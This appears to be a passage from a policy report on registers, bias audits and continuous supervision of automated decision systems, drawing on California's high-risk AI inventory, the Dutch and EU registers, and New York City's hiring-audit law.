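A regulator that wants to find shared models must first know which systems are in use. California's experience shows how difficult this can be. A 2023 state law requires an annual report on high-risk systems in state agencies. For the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies the legal definition and asked them to list their systems. It received 198 answers, none of which reported a high-risk system.

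This was implausible, because the prison and unemployment agencies had both answered, and both used software that seemed to fit the definition. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the prison department had used COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending, for at least a decade.

For the 2026 report, the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies. The total fell largely because it now counted the state university as one agency and not campus by campus. It received 175 answers and excused the other seven agencies, mostly because another agency had answered for them. This time the agencies reported six high-risk systems in use:

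| System | Agency | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prisons | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner needs |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Prisons | Priority for education and training, and how closely to supervise parole |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Prisons | Penalties for breaking parole, and when parole should end |
| Proctorio | State university | Whether a student cheated in an exam |
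| Turnitin's AI writing detector | State university | Whether AI wrote a student's essay |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Unemployment insurance | Which claimants must supply more information |

The report also lists a tool in development that checks cannabis packaging, and an abandoned experiment in which a language model screened job applications.

The count rose from zero to six although several of the systems were years old. According to KPBS, the department attributed the increase to examining the answers more thoroughly and questioning agencies about their systems. Each agency still decided for itself whether a system was high-risk. The department could advise and ask questions, but the inventory law gives it no power to stop a system.

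The definition also affected the count. Six agencies reported seven systems as high-risk, then withdrew them with the department's agreement. The transport agency withdrew two traffic tools because they inform research rather than decisions about individuals. A science museum had switched off the automated features of its camera system. The health agency withdrew a funding portal partly because it doesn't use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to determine eligibility.

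The law's non-exhaustive list of six areas may also have influenced the answers. The unemployment agency reported its fraud tool under a category of its own. The department's report notes that the six areas don't cover tax, and none of the tax agencies on its list reported a high-risk system. Some may have had no such systems, or may have thought the law's list was complete.

The department's follow-up interviews covered only agencies that had reported high-risk systems. This helps to remove systems that don't belong in the inventory but is less likely to reveal missing ones. About 165 agencies never reported a high-risk system. If 16 of them had overlooked one, interviews with 30 of the 165 chosen at random would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the 16. The department could also check procurement records for missing systems.

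### Transparency and predictability

The inventory has made some systems much easier to understand. It shows, for example, that the parole tracking system uses scores from the California Static Risk Assessment. One mistake in a criminal record could therefore affect a person's access to training, the penalty for a parole violation and the date when parole ends. A prisoner's lawyer could also use the inventory straight away to find out that the prison department can't change an automated score, and that someone who wants to appeal must write to the county that reported the criminal record.

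It does much less to make the systems predictable. None of the entries gives an error rate, so a reader can't estimate how many people a system will wrongly flag next year. The unemployment agency says in its entry that it monitors false positives, but not how many there are. It also says that staff review all output and that claimants can appeal to a judge.

KPBS, citing the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, reports that a fraud detection system at the agency paused benefits for 600,000 Californians between Christmas and New Year in 2020. The inventory entry does not mention this. Someone who read only the inventory would learn that the tool helps staff decide when to request more information, but would have no reason to expect a pause on that scale.

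A register could help with forecasts if it recorded the number of decisions, the share of flags that investigators confirmed, successful appeals, and the date of each new version. If 12 agencies used the same fraud tool and between 12% and 45% of their flags were right, a thirteenth agency couldn't predict its exact figure, but it would have good reason to doubt a supplier that promised 80%. An applicant still couldn't use the register to predict whether the system would flag them. For that, they would need the formula and threshold, which an agency may want to keep from people planning fraud.

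### Other registers and what the authorities can do

Other governments collect similar information but have different powers to act on it:

| Form of oversight | What the authority can learn | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's inventory | What agencies report about systems they consider high-risk | Question the agencies and report to the legislature |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | What public bodies publish about a system's purpose, data and human involvement | Nothing through the register itself, although other regulators can follow up |
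| US federal inventories | Each agency's annual list of AI uses, with "high-impact" uses marked | Require agencies to stop high-impact uses without basic safeguards, though agencies can grant themselves waivers |
| EU database and supervisors | Which high-risk systems are registered and, on request, their documentation and test data | Order corrections, withdraw a system from the market and impose fines |
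| New York City's audit law | Published summaries of bias audits, and complaints | Fine employers for each violation |

When the Dutch register opened in December 2022, there was no general legal duty to use it. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the register included only 5% of the AI systems that central government bodies had reported to the auditors. The register is still useful for the systems it covers because outsiders can compare its dates and descriptions with other accounts, as the entry on Amsterdam's Smart Check shows.

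Government agencies don't always keep good records of their AI uses, even when they are legally required to. Since December 2020, a presidential order has required US federal agencies to list their AI uses, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, examined 20 agencies' lists in 2023 and found that only five gave complete information for every use.

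In the EU, suppliers will have to register most stand-alone high-risk systems in a central database once the delayed duties begin, and public bodies will have to register their use of them. The public will not be able to see entries on law enforcement, migration and border control. The database will be most useful when supervisors combine it with their power to demand documents and test systems. For example, if three countries report problems with hiring tools, a supervisor could check whether the same supplier made all the tools.

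The 2026 amendment moves some of this supervision to the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the office will supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same supplier, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It could therefore examine one company's hiring tool across the whole EU. But if 20 suppliers build hiring tools on a language model made by another company, national authorities will supervise the tools while the AI Office supervises the model. They would have to share their findings to notice if all 20 tools rejected the same people.

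### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City took a narrower approach with Local Law 144, which covers some automated hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use this software have needed an independent bias audit from the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the highest such share for any group. The law sets no minimum ratio. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations.

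The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its result alone, gives the result more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that a score is only one factor among many and publish nothing. Because employers make this decision themselves, Lucas Wright and colleagues could not count violations in their 2024 check of employers. Bommasani and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

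New York City did little to check whether companies were following the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, most were sent to the wrong place.

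Even a completed audit may miss discrimination if it combines results for different jobs. Suppose software recommends 80 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and 40 of 100 white applicants and 80 of 100 Black applicants for another. The impact ratio for Black applicants to the first job is 0.5, and US regulators may suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Across both jobs, the software recommends 120 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio is 1.

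In the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. But Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and found that 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference too large to put down to chance. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. New York's official example appears to combine data from several employers, so an audit that follows it could miss these disparities. The researchers recommend that auditors examine each position separately.

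### Continuous supervision with automated tools

Registers and annual audits describe a system at one moment, but a supplier may update the model the following week. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommends that the regulator use AI to monitor results across many firms in close to real time. Mills argues that an update to a widely used model may cause changes at each firm that are too small for any of them to act on.

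The control charts described earlier show why this could work. Suppose 20 lenders use the same credit model, and each receives 1,000 applications a week and normally refuses 7%. An update raises the refusal rate to 8%. With an alarm limit of 9.4%, each lender has about a 5% chance of an alarm in a given week. On average, one of the 20 will get an alarm each week, and that lender may well dismiss it as chance. A regulator that combines all 20,000 applications can set its limit at about 7.5%, and has a 99% chance of detecting the change in the first week. It would then need to check whether refusals also rose at lenders that don't use the model, because a recession could raise them everywhere.

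To do this, the regulator has to know which lenders use the model and when the supplier updated it. It also needs figures that all firms calculate the same way. Mills recommends introducing the approach in stages, starting with the biggest risks and giving small firms more time. AI agents would sort firms' reports, compare evidence, request information and prepare possible actions. Human supervisors would approve any action and remain responsible for it. These are recommendations to the FCA's leaders, so there are no results yet to show whether the method would catch problems earlier.

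Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, support the proposal. They argue that supervision after the event works poorly for AI agents, because an agent's past mistake is little help in predicting what it will do next and any explanation it gives may be unreliable. Supervisors would need access to logs and test results while the system is running, and possibly the authority to suspend it. They also point out that a firm that monitors its system closely creates evidence that could be used against it, while a firm that barely monitors its system can plausibly claim ignorance. Automatic reporting to the regulator would reduce the advantage of weak monitoring.

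An automated supervisor may make the same mistakes as the systems it checks, and so fail to catch them. When Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. A regulator that uses a language model to examine lenders' decisions should therefore have people check a random sample of cases, including some in which the model found no problem.

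### Objections to central supervision

The most serious practical objection is probably that regulators have too few technical staff. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine information from many firms and recognise shared risks. They suggest that the law might require the major AI companies, which employ most of the experts, to do this analysis themselves. But the regulator would then depend on the companies it supervises. Such dependence is a common cause of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, although the researchers take responsibility for the views in it.

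Regulators can do a good deal without knowing how a model works. The New York auditors reviewed the same companies as the city and found 16 more possible violations. Comparing refusal rates or confirmed flags requires only basic statistics. For harder questions, regulators could give independent researchers access to the data. Pymetrics agreed that it could not edit or veto the study by Bommasani and colleagues, but the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from volunteering data. They therefore want legislators to consider making access compulsory, as the EU has done for very large online platforms.

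Reporting also costs money, and small organisations have fewer staff to do it. Mills acknowledges that continuous reporting may challenge firms' existing systems, but argues that it could replace many of the separate requests that regulators now send. Governments could also limit the burden by asking for a few figures about the systems that affect people most. A benefit office that already keeps the logs and charts described earlier would have most of these figures. Reporting would cost more for an office without those records, but without them it would also have little idea how its own system performs.

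Agencies and suppliers often have reasons for secrecy. Publishing every detail of a fraud model could help people evade it, and source code may contain trade secrets. A closed section of a register, like the EU's, lets supervisors see what the public can't. But the public has to trust those supervisors, because journalists can't check whether they missed anything. An agency could usually publish error rates and appeal results without revealing the formula, so these are weak reasons to withhold them.

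Central rules may also make systems fail in the same way. If a regulator approves one fairness test, suppliers will design their models to pass it, and may all neglect the same people. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warns that standardised decisions can create stricter bottlenecks, because the same few characteristics determine access to many opportunities. A regulator can reduce this risk by standardising what organisations report while letting them choose different models and additional tests. However, each model then needs its own checks, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models from different suppliers may still reject the same people.

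Hedden and Raghavan describe another option, favoured by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, in which each employer adds some randomness to its screening. Suppose each of ten employers has a recruiter read a random tenth of the applications that its model rejects. An applicant rejected by all ten models then has a 65% chance that at least one recruiter will read their application. This takes staff time, and if the number of interviews is fixed, some people the models would have chosen lose their places. It also gives employers evidence about people their models would have excluded, which they could use to check whether those rejections were right.
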